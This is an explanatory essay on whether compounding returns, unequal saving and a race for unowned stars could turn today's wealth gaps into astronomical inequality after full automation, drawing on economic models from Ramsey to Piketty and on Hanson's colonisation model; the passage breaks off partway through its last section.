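# Would compounding returns and space expansion turn today's wealth gaps into astronomical inequality?

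## What compounding does to shares and to gaps

In recent years, some economists and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked how wealth would build up and pass between generations if machines did all the work. Most households now live on wages. Without wages, people would live on what they own or what others give them, and the wealth they held when the change came would matter far more than it does today.

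Suppose one person owns $100,000 and another owns $10 million on the day machines take over all work. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, protects both fortunes from theft and state seizure and enforces every contract. Each fortune is invested and passed down through generations of heirs. The richer person's heirs start with a hundred times as much, and a thousand years later they may still have a hundred times as much, or they may have nearly everything. The outcome depends mostly on how fast each fortune grows, because over that long, small differences in growth rate matter more than large differences in the starting sum.

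### The abundance argument and the worry

One response is that the outcome hardly matters, because everyone will be rich. The strongest form of this abundance argument starts from how much growth full automation could bring. If world output rose a thousandfold, one tenth of one percent of it would equal everything the world produces now. A tax or gift too small for the rich to notice could then give everyone else a level of comfort that only the wealthy have today. Existing owners could keep their claims and would have little reason to oppose this arrangement, and nobody would need to enforce equality to end poverty.

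The essayist Scott Alexander has made versions of this case on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* says that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, might let even the poor live like kings, but grants that it may still feel wrong for a few immortal trillionaires to hold most of the cosmos. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which governments pay every person a dividend of $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Alexander calls the scenario a wish list, not a prediction, and the dividend depends on yearly growth that reaches triple digits. *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* argues that because Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, the worst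 outcome for a reader in a world of oligarchs is to own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

The argument applies only to people who start with some wealth, because growth multiplies what people already have. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Someone has to transfer at least a little to these people, by law or by charity, before they can share in the abundance.

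Some people still worry that compounding will turn present gaps into astronomical ones. Trammell and Patel expect that, without strong redistribution, approximately everything will end up with the people who were richest at the transition and who then save the most. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a reply to the closing part of the AI Futures Project's scenario, argues that this matters even in a rich world because the gap would affect how long people live, not just what luxuries they own. A thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times the usable energy of one, and usable energy can ultimately be turned into computation and years of life. On that view, someone with one galaxy would live a very long time, but about a thousand times less than someone with a thousand.

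### Terms

Capital is everything productive other than human work: machines, buildings, computers, robots, land. In a barber's shop the chair and scissors are capital and the cutting is labour. The word invites confusion with money, and *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* opens with a note to readers who had taken it that way, pointing out that it covers factories and data centres as well. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any work a person can.)

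The capital share is the part of income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. If the barber's shop has $100 left after paying for supplies, and $70 goes to the barbers and $30 to the owner, its capital share is 30%. Trammell and Patel put the historical range for the developed economies as a whole at 20% to 40%. Budget economists now also treat a rise in the capital share as a standard possibility. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) include it among the long-term scenarios for which they work out the effects of AI on US federal debt and policy.

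Full automation means that machines can do all work, so labour no longer limits production. People can still work under full automation. For example, some customers may keep paying a human barber, who may even earn well, but plenty of machines can give haircuts that most people would accept instead.

A superintelligence is much more capable than a genius-level machine. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the United States and China halt AI development in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human minds, and guards keep billions of these systems inside secured data centres. Alexander concedes in his account of the plan that the same guards could not hold a superintelligence. This difference matters for the two heirs because genius-level machines are enough to end wages, but protecting every property title on Earth and beyond for thousands of years probably takes something stronger.

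Even when two people earn the same return on capital, the richer one's fortune grows faster if she saves a larger fraction of her income. After full automation nearly all income is a return on capital, so a fortune's growth rate is the return multiplied by the saving rate, which is the fraction of income not spent. Suppose capital earns 10% a year. The owner of $10 million has an income of $1 million. If she spends $200,000, her saving rate is 80% and her fortune grows at 8%. The owner of $100,000 has an income of $10,000. If he spends $8,000, his saving rate is 20% and his fortune grows at 2%.

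Trammell and Patel doubt that smaller savers are held back only by the need to pay for basics, which higher returns would soon ease. Their reason is that people with higher incomes save a larger fraction of their income all the way up the distribution, well beyond the point where food and rent limit saving.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one owner has everything. In a town of a hundred people where one resident owns all the wealth, it is 0.99. For the United States, Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The coefficient depends only on each person's share of the total, so if every American's wealth were multiplied by a million, the coefficient for wealth would still be 0.75.

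### Equal rates and unequal rates

A fortune W that grows at a steady rate g becomes W·e^(gt) after t years, where e is the constant 2.718. If the two families' fortunes grow at rates g1 (the richer) and g2 (the poorer), the ratio between them after t years is

100 · e^((g1 − g2)t).

If both fortunes grow at the same rate g, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays at 100 to 1, but the difference in dollars, $9.9 million · e^(gt), grows exponentially. In the table, prices are constant and nobody pays tax. The smaller fortune always grows at 5% a year after spending, and the larger one grows at 5%, 6% or 15%.

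| Years | Smaller fortune (5%) | Larger fortune at 5% | Larger fortune at 6% | Larger fortune at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $10 million (100 to 1) | $10 million (100 to 1) | $10 million (100 to 1) |
| 50 | $1.2 million | $122 million (100 to 1) | $201 million (165 to 1) | $18 billion (about 15,000 to 1) |
| 100 | $15 million | $1.5 billion (100 to 1) | $4.0 billion (272 to 1) | $33 trillion (about 2.2 million to 1) |
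| 200 | $2.2 billion | $220 billion (100 to 1) | $1.6 trillion (739 to 1) | $107 million trillion (about 49 billion to 1) |

The equal-growth column shows why the abundance argument is persuasive. After 92 years the poorer family owns $10 million, as much as the richer family had at the start, and at 20% a year it gets there in 23 years. By then the gap between the families has grown from $9.9 million to almost a billion dollars. Equal growth would also preserve today's extreme ratios. SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026 made Elon Musk the first dollar trillionaire, according to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026). A trillion dollars is ten million times $100,000, and that ratio would be the same in any later century if both fortunes grew at the same rate.

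Ratios between two families do not yet tell us who owns the world. For that we need an owner's share of all wealth. Let an owner start with a share s and grow faster than everyone else by d a year. The owner's wealth relative to the rest of the world's is s/(1 − s) at the start and grows as e^(dt), so it reaches one half of the total when

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / d.

An owner with 1% of all wealth and an advantage of one percentage point would reach half in ln(99)/0.01, or about 460 years. With a ten-point advantage, it would take about 46 years. The owner's share then grows more slowly because there is less left to gain. With the one-point advantage, going from half to 99% would take about another 460 years.

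The starting share enters this formula only through its logarithm. An owner who begins with a billionth of all wealth, ten million times less than 1%, needs about 2,070 years at a one-point advantage and 207 years at ten points, only four and a half times as long as an owner who begins with 1%. A head start alone keeps the ratio between two fortunes constant, and the ratio keeps growing only if the richer owner's wealth continues to grow faster. The popular picture, in which people end up owning galaxies because they own a little more today, therefore puts too much emphasis on the head start. A lasting difference in growth rates can also close a gap. If the family with $100,000 grew one point faster than the family with $10 million, it would catch up after about 460 years.

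An advantage in growth is hard to sustain, partly because heirs divide fortunes. Scott Alexander points out on Astral Codex Ten that a tycoon with four children leaves each a quarter of the fortune, and if each of those has four, the grandchildren get a sixteenth. If two families have the same number of heirs, this division doesn't change the ratio of their wealth per heir. But if one has four heirs per generation and the other two, and a generation lasts thirty years, the larger family's wealth per heir grows about 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the smaller family's. That is more than enough to offset a one-point advantage in returns. Alexander doubts that this will preserve equality, since some rich owners will keep their fortunes whole. The arithmetic supports him, because a single undivided fortune with a lasting advantage would eventually make up nearly all wealth.

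The formulas above use continuous rates, while most people quote growth per year, and the difference matters when growth is very fast. *Introducing Plan A* has an example in which the United States grows by 150% a year and China by 100%, and the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese rises ninefold in ten years. Each year the American economy multiplies by 2.5 and the Chinese by 2, so the ratio rises by 25%. This corresponds to a difference of about 22 points in continuous rates, much less than the 50-point difference in annual rates.

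### Three claims that come apart

People who say that compounding will produce astronomical inequality may mean that the gap will grow, that shares will diverge, or that the process has no upper bound. These are separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

When all wealth grows at the same rate, the dollar gaps between people grow even though their shares of the total stay frozen. The Gini coefficient does not change either, because it depends only on those shares. Anyone who objects to a billion-dollar gap between two families whose wealth ratio has stayed the same is objecting to something other than rising relative inequality, perhaps to the power that a billion dollars buys.

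Shares diverge when some owners' wealth persistently grows faster than others', so that their fraction of the total tends towards one. This requires lasting differences in saving, returns or the division of estates, but it doesn't require growth. Suppose the richer family loses 1% of its wealth a year and the poorer loses 3%. After a century, the gap between them has shrunk from $9.9 million to about $3.7 million, while the ratio of their wealth has risen from 100 to 739.

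The claim that there is no upper bound is about the total. At 5% a year, a fortune multiplies by about 5 × 10²¹ in a thousand years, and whether there could be enough physical goods to match that figure is a question for physics. A finite total would cap the gap, since nobody's lead can exceed it. But shares could still change, because owners who spend less than their income can keep buying from owners who spend more, even when nobody is creating anything new. This happens in the scenario that *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticises, where some people buy up other people's galaxies.

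### Where the stars come in

Two separate bodies of thought bear on these claims. One is economists' work on who ends up owning the capital that people build, save and bequeath. The other, which goes back to a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, concerns what happens when colonists race for unowned stars. The two came together only after 2024, when writers on AI began to suppose that shares held today might one day buy a galaxy. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects that idea, arguing that it takes a great lack of imagination to expect property rights to survive such an upheaval.

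Others accept the premise and ask how it would work. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes that every spacecraft leaving the solar system carry a superintelligence that enforces property rights at the destination. It warns that without some arrangement like this, people might race to claim as much as they can and waste much of what they claim on going faster.

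The compounding formula leaves out resources that nobody owns yet. Even if a superintelligence protects what the two families already have, that doesn't determine who gets these resources. If unclaimed stars go to whoever arrives first, and money buys earlier and faster ships, the richer family's head start may let it keep growing faster than the poorer one, which it could not do if shares were frozen. If instead each family received an equal claim worth a billion dollars, their holdings would be $1.01 billion and $1.0001 billion, and the ratio between them would fall from 100:1 to 1.01:1 without either family losing any money.

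## 1928 to 2014: economic models of who ends up owning the capital

Shares of wealth diverge only if some fortunes keep growing faster than others. Since 1928, economists have proposed that patience, better investment rules, luck, or the size of the fortune itself could sustain this faster growth. Most of their models describe an economy that still needs workers, and the results often depend on this.

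### Patience

*A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928) worked out how much of its income a nation should save. On the last two pages, Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, considered families that live for ever and differ in their discount rate, the rate at which someone values future consumption less than present consumption. He assumed that some finite income gives people all the satisfaction they can have, a state he called bliss, and that nobody can survive below some much lower income. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate saves until it reaches bliss, and a family whose discount rate is above it runs down its capital until it reaches subsistence. Society would settle into two classes, the thrifty and the improvident. Ramsey described this end state without proving that an economy would reach it, and economists came to call it Ramsey's conjecture.

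The mechanism is a falling return on capital. Suppose a patient family discounts the future at 3% a year, an impatient one discounts it at 5%, and capital earns 6%. Both families save, because the return exceeds their discount rates. As capital grows while the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less to output, and the return falls. At 5% the impatient family stops saving, but the patient family continues, which pushes the return lower. The impatient family then starts spending its capital. The return settles at 3%, where the patient family is content to keep what it has. At that return, if the impatient family's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, it cuts its spending by about 2% a year until its capital is gone and it lives on wages alone.

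Robert Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that when households have different but constant discount rates, the most patient one owns all the capital in the steady state. Mitra and Sorger (2013) showed that in a version where households cannot borrow, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, whatever the starting distribution.

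Starting wealth has no effect on this final outcome. If the patient family begins with $1,000 and the impatient one with $1 billion, the patient family still ends up with all the capital. In this model, today's richest families stay the richest only if they are also the most patient. The impatient families keep their wages, which make up 70% of all income in an economy with a capital share of 30%, but full automation would eliminate those wages.

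The result assumes, among other things, that discount rates never change. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, notes that people may become more patient as they grow richer, and so keep saving at returns they would once have found too low. This would give starting wealth some of the influence it lacks in Becker's model.

Another assumption is that dynasties never end. Ramsey also worked out the case in which people care nothing for their heirs, start work without capital and spend all their savings before they die, so no fortune outlasts its owner. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, found that less patient households can also sometimes keep part of the capital if the population is growing and new people arrive owning nothing. New arrivals can keep capital scarce enough for the return to stay above the most patient household's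 discount rate, so that others also find it worth saving.

Limits on borrowing affect how poor the losers become. In Ramsey's model, impatient families could borrow until the interest left them barely enough to live on, so their creditors took most of their wages as well as their capital. A ban on borrowing against future wages protects them from this.

The fall in the return also matters. The economist Takashi Hayashi points out that if the interest rate stayed constant, households would split into a class whose wealth dwindles and a class whose wealth grows without limit. At a constant 4%, for example, families with discount rates of 2% and 3% would both grow richer for ever. But the wealth of the family with the 2% rate would grow about one percentage point faster each year, so its share of their combined wealth would still approach 100%.

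### Investment rules

Households that save the same fraction of their wealth can still get richer at different rates if they invest differently. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire and can reinvest his winnings. Under the Kelly rule, he chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth. For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, he stakes a fraction of his wealth equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing.

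*The Kelly Criterion*, an online tutorial, gives the example of a player who starts with $100 and bets on heads in 300 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The Kelly rule is to stake 60% − 40% = 20% of current wealth on each toss. The table shows the outcome for several stakes when heads comes up exactly 180 times, the expected number.

| Stake on each toss | Long-run growth per toss | Final wealth |
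|---|---|---|
| $1 every time | falls as wealth rises | $160 |
| 10% of wealth | 1.5% | about $9,100 |
| 20% of wealth (Kelly rule) | 2.0% | about $42,000 |
| 40% of wealth | −0.2% | about $48 |
| Everything | ruin at the first tail | $0 |

A player who stakes 40% of his money on each toss of the same favourable coin still loses money, because a win and a loss together turn $100 into $84. Staking everything gives the highest average wealth, which grows by 20% a toss, but that average is high because a few survivors would be enormously rich. The player has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten tosses. Kelly showed that in an endless game, someone who follows his rule will almost surely get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead. He also noted that the rule depends on reinvestment. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings,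 he should pick the bet with the highest expected gain.

In a market, unlike a casino, the odds depend on what other investors do. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) summarise their 1992 proof that, in this setting, a trader whose rule gives the highest expected growth in the share of total wealth eventually owns everything. Prices then end up where they would be if nobody else were trading. When all traders save at the same rate, the winning rule is to divide savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities, which is the Kelly rule.

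Suppose one asset pays out only in wet years, which have a 60% chance, and another pays out only in dry years. If two investors save at the same rate, the wealth of one who splits her savings 60–40 between the assets grows on average about 2% a year faster than that of one who splits his 50–50, whatever the prices are. If they start with equal wealth, she is typically a hundred times richer after about 230 years. But if she saves 95% of her wealth each year and he saves 98%, his advantage from saving is about 3% a year, which outweighs her better portfolio, and he eventually owns nearly all of their combined wealth.

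A rational investor who dislikes risk may accept slower growth in exchange for less risk, and her share of total wealth then gradually shifts to people who accept more. Blume and Easley add that market selection can fail when markets are incomplete, meaning that people cannot buy a claim on every possible outcome. Overoptimistic traders may then push asset prices so high that sensible traders choose to spend more now, which shrinks their share of wealth.

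### Luck

Wealth can concentrate even when everyone is equally patient and equally skilled. Fernholz and Fernholz (2014), in *Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth*, modelled identical households that live forever and each face their own uninsurable investment risks. In the model, without redistribution, wealth concentrates until all of it is at the top.

Wealth gaps grow because lucky and unlucky years multiply wealth, and nothing pulls the winners and losers back together. In *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, Bouchaud and Mézard (2000) suggested a level of risk at which a family's wealth rises or falls by about 14% in a typical year. If nothing else affected wealth, a family luckier than five-sixths of the others would be about 15 times as rich after a century as one unluckier than five-sixths, and about 5,700 times as rich after a thousand years.

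Luck can also change who is richest. According to *Financial accumulation implies ever-increasing wealth inequality* (2018), one person owns nearly everything most of the time, but over very long periods there can be moments when the fortune passes quickly to someone else. *Equal opportunities lead to maximum wealth inequality* (2022) extends the concentration result to all efficient markets, where nobody has a built-in advantage. Equal chances therefore still lead to very unequal wealth when people keep reinvesting their winnings.

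Trade between people can stop this. Bouchaud and Mézard, both physicists, wrote the change in person i's wealth as

dW_i/dt = η_i W_i + J(W̄ − W_i),

where η_i is a random return, W̄ is average wealth and J is the rate at which people spend their wealth on what others sell. Each person pays out a fraction J of their own wealth and receives a fraction J of the average, so the rich pay out more than they get back. The distribution then settles into a shape in which the number of people richer than W falls in proportion to W^(−μ) at the top, with

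μ = 1 + J/σ²,

where σ measures how random returns are. If σ is 10% and people exchange 1% of their wealth a year, μ is 2, so a quarter as many people have at least $2 billion as have at least $1 billion. Rich and poor change places over about a hundred years.

This holds when everyone trades with everyone. When Bouchaud and Mézard simulated people who each traded with only about four others, a handful ended up with a substantial share of all wealth once J/σ² fell below roughly 0.3. In their model, taxes reduce inequality if the state redistributes the revenue equally. But a capital tax whose revenue isn't redistributed can increase inequality when there is also an income tax.

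Benhabib, Bisin and Zhu (2011), in *The Distribution of Wealth and Fiscal Policy*, studied luck among households that die and leave bequests. A new generation starts with wealth

w_(n+1) = α·w_n + β,

where w_n is what the previous generation started with, α reflects its return on that wealth, its spending and its taxes, and β is what earnings add. Both α and β vary by luck. The very rich in this model come from dynasties with a long streak of high returns, and luck in wages matters little at the top.

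Returns do vary this much between households. Benhabib and colleagues cite estimates that the standard deviation of yearly gains on owner-occupied homes is about 15%. They also report that 75% of all private business equity belongs to households with at least half their net worth in it, so few of its owners can spread their risk.

Shares stabilize in this model because α shrinks an inheritance in a typical generation, while wages help rebuild it. Without wages, nothing would rebuild a fortune that had shrunk, so the model cannot simply be applied to a fully automated economy. Capital and estate taxes also reduce concentration at the top, since they fall hardest on families with lucky streaks. Institutions that make children's returns depend less on their parents' have the same effect. In a related model, Fernholz (2016), *A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth*, found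 that inequality depends only on how much investment risk households bear and how strongly their wealth tends to move back towards the average.

### Piketty's argument

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the rich consistently save a larger part of their income and earn higher returns, so inequality grows from generation to generation until a shock such as a large war interrupts it. He attributed the higher returns to large funds being able to hire better managers and choose from a wider range of investments.

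His best-known evidence came from American university endowments. They returned an average of 8.2% a year after inflation between 1980 and 2010, according to a passage that Shaplin (2014) reproduces in *In order to gain a better understanding of unequal returns*. At that rate, a fund would grow more than tenfold in thirty years if the university spent none of it. The largest endowments earned higher returns than the small ones.

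Chief Investment Officer's *The Yale (and Harvard, Stanford, MIT…) Model* describes a paper by Tuo Chen of Columbia University, *Do The Rich Know Better?*, on endowments between 2000 and 2013. The paper also finds that larger endowments earned more, with a return 8% higher for the biggest than for the smallest. But after adjusting for risk, the advantage becomes negligible or even negative. This suggests that large endowments earn higher returns because they take more risk, rather than because they know more about investing.

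This weakens Piketty's explanation more than his conclusion. By Kelly's reasoning, taking more risk makes an investor's wealth grow faster in the long run, up to a growth-maximising level. If small investors take less risk because they cannot afford a bad decade, the rich can pull ahead without any special knowledge. Beyond that level, extra risk slows growth, and some large fortunes will shrink because of it.

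### The dispute over substitutes and complements

The standard objection to Piketty is that the return on capital falls as the rich accumulate more of it. Capital and labour are gross complements if adding capital lowers capital's share of income, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. Trammell and Patel compare gross complements to a desert where a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs a new well earns more, but if they all dig until the desert becomes a swamp, the price of water falls so much that together they earn less. In the same way, when the rich build more machines than workers can use well, returns fall and wages rise, which tends to limit income inequality.

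The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Capital and labour are substitutes when the elasticity is above one and complements when it is below. Suppose capital receives 30% of income and capital per worker doubles. With a constant elasticity of 2, capital's share rises to about 38%, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it falls to about 18%. At 0.5, each additional 1% of capital at first lowers the return by about 1.4%, so owners as a group lose income. At 0.8, their share would still fall, but their total income would grow.

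Most of the evidence suggests that capital and labour are complements. Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review in which Knoblach and co-authors collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies dating from 1961 to 2017. The review's finding that capital does not easily replace labour is very robust, at least for the United States. Carroll and Young (2018) found that few long-run estimates come near 1.33, and they expect short-run values to be even lower. Consistent with this, among the countries with the most advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Trammell and Patel also argue from history that if machines had long been able to replace workers easily, capital could have driven growth by itself, and each improvement in technology could have permanently raised the growth rate. Instead, the leading economies have grown fairly steadily for centuries.

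Piketty's evidence that capital and labour are substitutes came from Britain and France, which both had less capital relative to output in the middle of the twentieth century than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, this scarcity should have raised capital's share of income, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those decades, as Piketty himself stresses, and that this could have held down its returns. They also cite 2014 work by Matthew Rognlie, who found that the capital stock and the capital share in the two countries moved in opposite directions, as they would if capital and labour were complements, once he allowed for depreciation and changes in the price of capital goods and left out housing.

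Leaving out housing makes sense for this test, because a house provides shelter with almost no labour, so including it would reveal little about whether machines can replace workers. It makes less sense for measuring who is rich, since a landlord's rent is also income from capital. Rognlie's result is therefore evidence against Piketty's account of production, but it leaves open how much housing has contributed to inequality. The case against Piketty's account of production is strong, but all these estimates describe past technology, and machines that could do all work would make capital a substitute for labour.

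The objection also doesn't address Piketty's claims about saving and returns, because it concerns how much income goes to capital, while those claims concern who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel illustrate the difference with carrots. Two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects income inequality because carrots generate so little income. Similarly, a few families could own nearly all the capital while most income still went to workers, as in Becker's steady state.

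Falling returns do slow the concentration of ownership. For the two owners in the earlier example, who save 80% and 20% of their income, if the return fell from 10% to 5%, the gap between their wealth's growth rates would shrink from six percentage points a year to three. Rising wages also give people without capital something to save.

### What has broken up fortunes

Lasting advantages of a few percentage points a year would have put nearly all wealth in very few hands long ago if nothing had worked against them. One reason this hasn't happened is that some heirs spend what they inherit. A dynasty can keep a low discount rate only if each generation is as patient as the last. If one heir in four squanders nine-tenths of the fortune and a generation lasts thirty years, the dynasty loses about 1.9 percentage points of growth a year on average, enough to cancel many of the advantages in the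 models above.

Dividing estates among children can also narrow the gaps if rich families have more heirs than others. Benhabib and colleagues gave every household one child, so their model leaves this effect out.

War can destroy a great deal of capital, but it changes owners' shares of the total only if some lose a larger fraction than others. Taxes can target large fortunes more precisely. A 40% estate tax that exempts small fortunes, collected once every thirty years, slows the growth of large ones by about 1.7 percentage points a year relative to the rest. In simulations, Benhabib and colleagues found that capital and estate taxes could have a very strong effect on the top of the wealth distribution.

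New firms have made people rich who did not inherit their wealth. Much of each year's growth comes from small companies that expand very fast, largely by taking business from established ones, a pattern that Trammell and Patel call the "Luttmer rocket". Founders and early employees own a large part of these companies while they grow, which widens inequality within a generation. But it also means that the biggest new fortunes have not gone entirely to the biggest investors of the past, who have had to share the gains because they needed the founders' work.

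## 1998: Hanson's model of a race for unowned stars

The models of saving and investment cover capital that already has an owner, but nobody owns the stars. Robin Hanson's model of who would get them began as an attempt to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, which could have been spreading for billions of years. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) objected that astronomers had mostly relied on their intuitions about how societies behave. The Harvard astronomer Michael Papagiannis, for example, argued in 1984 that only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive to populate the galaxy. Hanson asked instead which colonists would be at the outer edge of an expanding civilisation after a very long time, and his answer doesn't depend on what most of the civilisation's members want.

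### How the race works

Colonists in the model send out self-replicating probes called seeds. Most break down or hit dust on the way. A seed that reaches a star builds industry there and grows into a colony, which later launches many new seeds towards stars further out.

Hanson assumed that the first seed to land at a star would own it, because nothing travels faster than light and he found it hard to see how anyone could enforce a title to a star that nobody had reached. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also notes that, because of this speed limit, whoever moves first could start settling space before others could intercept them.

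The main equation gives the number of seeds that one colony can expect to deliver to the next stars:

G = R / (C · A).

R is the resources the colony has accumulated by launch, minus those used for the launch site. C is the resources needed to make each seed, so the colony launches R/C seeds. A is the average number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight. R rises with the time colonists spend at a star, A rises with the distance the seeds fly, and C rises with their speed.

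Let x be the distance of a flight and T the time from one landing to the next, including both the stay and the flight. Colonists then advance at an average speed of x/T. At the leading edge, where every star ahead is still free, they end up making the choices that

maximise x/T subject to G ≥ 1.

In an invented example, seeds fly 100 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 200 years, and one in 1,024 survives. A colony starts with the resources of one seed and doubles them every 10 years, so after 100 years it can launch 1,024 seeds, of which one survives on average. A generation therefore lasts 300 years, and the wave of colonists moves at a third of the speed of light. The table compares this choice with three others.

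| Years at each star | Seeds launched | Survivors per colony (G) | Years per generation (T) | Average speed (x/T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 512 | 0.5 | 290 | 34.5% of light speed |
| 100 | 1,024 | 1 | 300 | 33.3% |
| 110 | 2,048 | 2 | 310 | 32.3% |
| 300, spending the extra growth on themselves | 1,024 | 1 | 500 | 20% |

Colonists who leave after 90 years move fastest, but their numbers halve every generation, so after ten generations a thousand colonies would dwindle to about one. Those who stay 110 years double their numbers each generation but move more slowly than they could. Of these choices, staying 100 years gives a lineage (a colony and all its descendants) the highest speed it can sustain. The colonists in the last row launch just as many seeds but spend two more centuries enjoying their star. They fall about 13 light years further behind the fastest lineage every century.

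### Why selection sets the speed

Suppose everyone at the edge stays 110 years at each star. If a few colonists leave slightly earlier, they still produce more than one successor each, and their descendants reach the next stars first and become the new edge. Other colonists can then overtake them by leaving even earlier, until G falls to 1 and leaving any sooner would make a lineage shrink. This happens even if nobody is trying to win. Colonists who prefer to stay and enjoy their star may live very well, but they will not be at the front.

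Hanson cites Blume and Easley's 1992 proof about traders as an earlier example of selection in economics. The colonists in his model compete for position in space rather than for wealth, and growing in number helps them only if they can turn that growth into speed.

The argument works only if colonists' values vary enough that some try a faster strategy, colonies are free to act on those values, and the expansion lasts for many generations. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, so nobody can catch up by inventing a better engine.

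*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (Starling and Forgan, 2013) gives Hanson only weak support. It simulates a galaxy where some civilisations use up their home planets and others look after them. When nobody could travel between stars, the most careful civilisations outnumbered the most destructive by about five to one. Once interstellar travel was fast enough, the destructive ones dominated. But Starling and Forgan let only destructive civilisations travel between stars, and gave the most destructive ones the fastest ships, so the result is little evidence about whether selection would favour them.

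Selection also affects when colonists leave. Suppose that in the invented example they need another 20 years at each stop to land and build a launcher. With flights of 100 light years, the wave moves at 31.3% of light speed. If they left after 50 years of growth, they could launch only 32 seeds. At the same risk per light year, one of these would survive a flight of 50 light years, and the wave would move at 29.4% of light speed. Longer flights make the wave faster because they require fewer stops, so selection favors colonists who keep growing. But if growth slows after a century, so that resources take 20 years to double, staying long enough to launch the seeds needed for a flight of 110 light years would reduce the speed to 30.6%.

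Hanson proved more generally that if the risk per light year is constant, colonists at the leading edge don't launch until growth at their star has begun to slow. He suggested that if the first colonists had the preferences that selection would later favour, they would not leave the solar system until economic growth there, which has historically tended to speed up, had slowed.

### Life at the front and behind it

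At the leading edge, losses between stars cancel out the growth at each star. In the example, a colony grows by about 7% a year for a century, and its colonists then spend everything they have built on 1,024 seeds. On average, only about one seed survives the flight, so the lineage ends up with no more colonies than before. If each seed's fate is independent, a colony has about a 37% chance of leaving no successor.

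Hanson treats the colonists as indifferent to this risk. A lineage with many colonies spreads its stake over a huge number of separate flights, so the losses average out, unlike those of the coin-tosser who staked everything. Hanson acknowledges that this reasoning is weaker for dangers that strike a whole region at once, such as a gamma-ray burst.

Because so many seeds die, colonists will pay a great deal for hardier ones. If the risk per light year is constant, making seeds twice as hardy reduces the number needed for one survivor to its square root. In the example, that number falls from 1,024 to 32, so colonists would pay up to 32 times as much for each seed. Hanson himself gives the example of a million hardier seeds being worth a trillion plain ones.

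Bad luck and small delays gradually push most lineages back from the edge. Colonists behind the edge find more of the stars already taken. If Q is the chance that a seed lands at a free star, a colony founds G·Q new colonies on average, and Q falls as stars fill up. Later generations respond by staying longer at each star before launching. They also accept poorer stars and spend more on finding out which ones are still free. But they will not tolerate very slow growth, so some stars remain empty.

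Selection favours patient colonists, much as Becker's economy favours patient households. These colonists will wait any length of time for an investment whose returns keep up with the wave, but they value returns less if they would leave them further behind it.

### What burns

Hanson (1999) explained to a reader in a mailing-list post, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, that the colonists use up only what helps a seed grow quickly into a site that can launch more seeds. The title of his paper can wrongly suggest that they use up everything. If seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, for example, a wave might leave many asteroids but few comets. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that turns kindling to ash and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

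Hanson used this model to explain why the sky could look empty even if a wave of colonists had already passed through. Capturing most of a star's light or mining its mass might take too long to be worth a delay, so colonists would leave them behind. Anyone remaining after the main launch would also be in a hurry to leave. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby sunlike stars in which local matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light.

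The prediction that resources would go unused is less certain than the argument about speed. In *The Great Filter*, written in September 1998, Hanson expected humanity's descendants to use almost all the matter and energy they could economically reach. He took the apparent emptiness of space as strong evidence that no such expansion had come through our region. In the 1999 post he agreed with another reader that a second wave might live on what the first had left, and perhaps a third and fourth after that. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models civilisations that visibly change every region they occupy.

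If later waves come, slower lineages could own a great deal. The first wave would have taken the resources that support rapid growth, but people who wanted to live at a star for a billion years might prefer the resources it left behind. Hanson calculated that a second wave from the same origin, moving at 79% of the first wave's speed, would reach about half as much volume as the first.

### Who gets the stars

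In the model, new territory goes to the lineages that spend the most on expansion. In the invented example, the colonists who stay 300 years are like a family with a low saving rate, because they consume growth that others reinvest.

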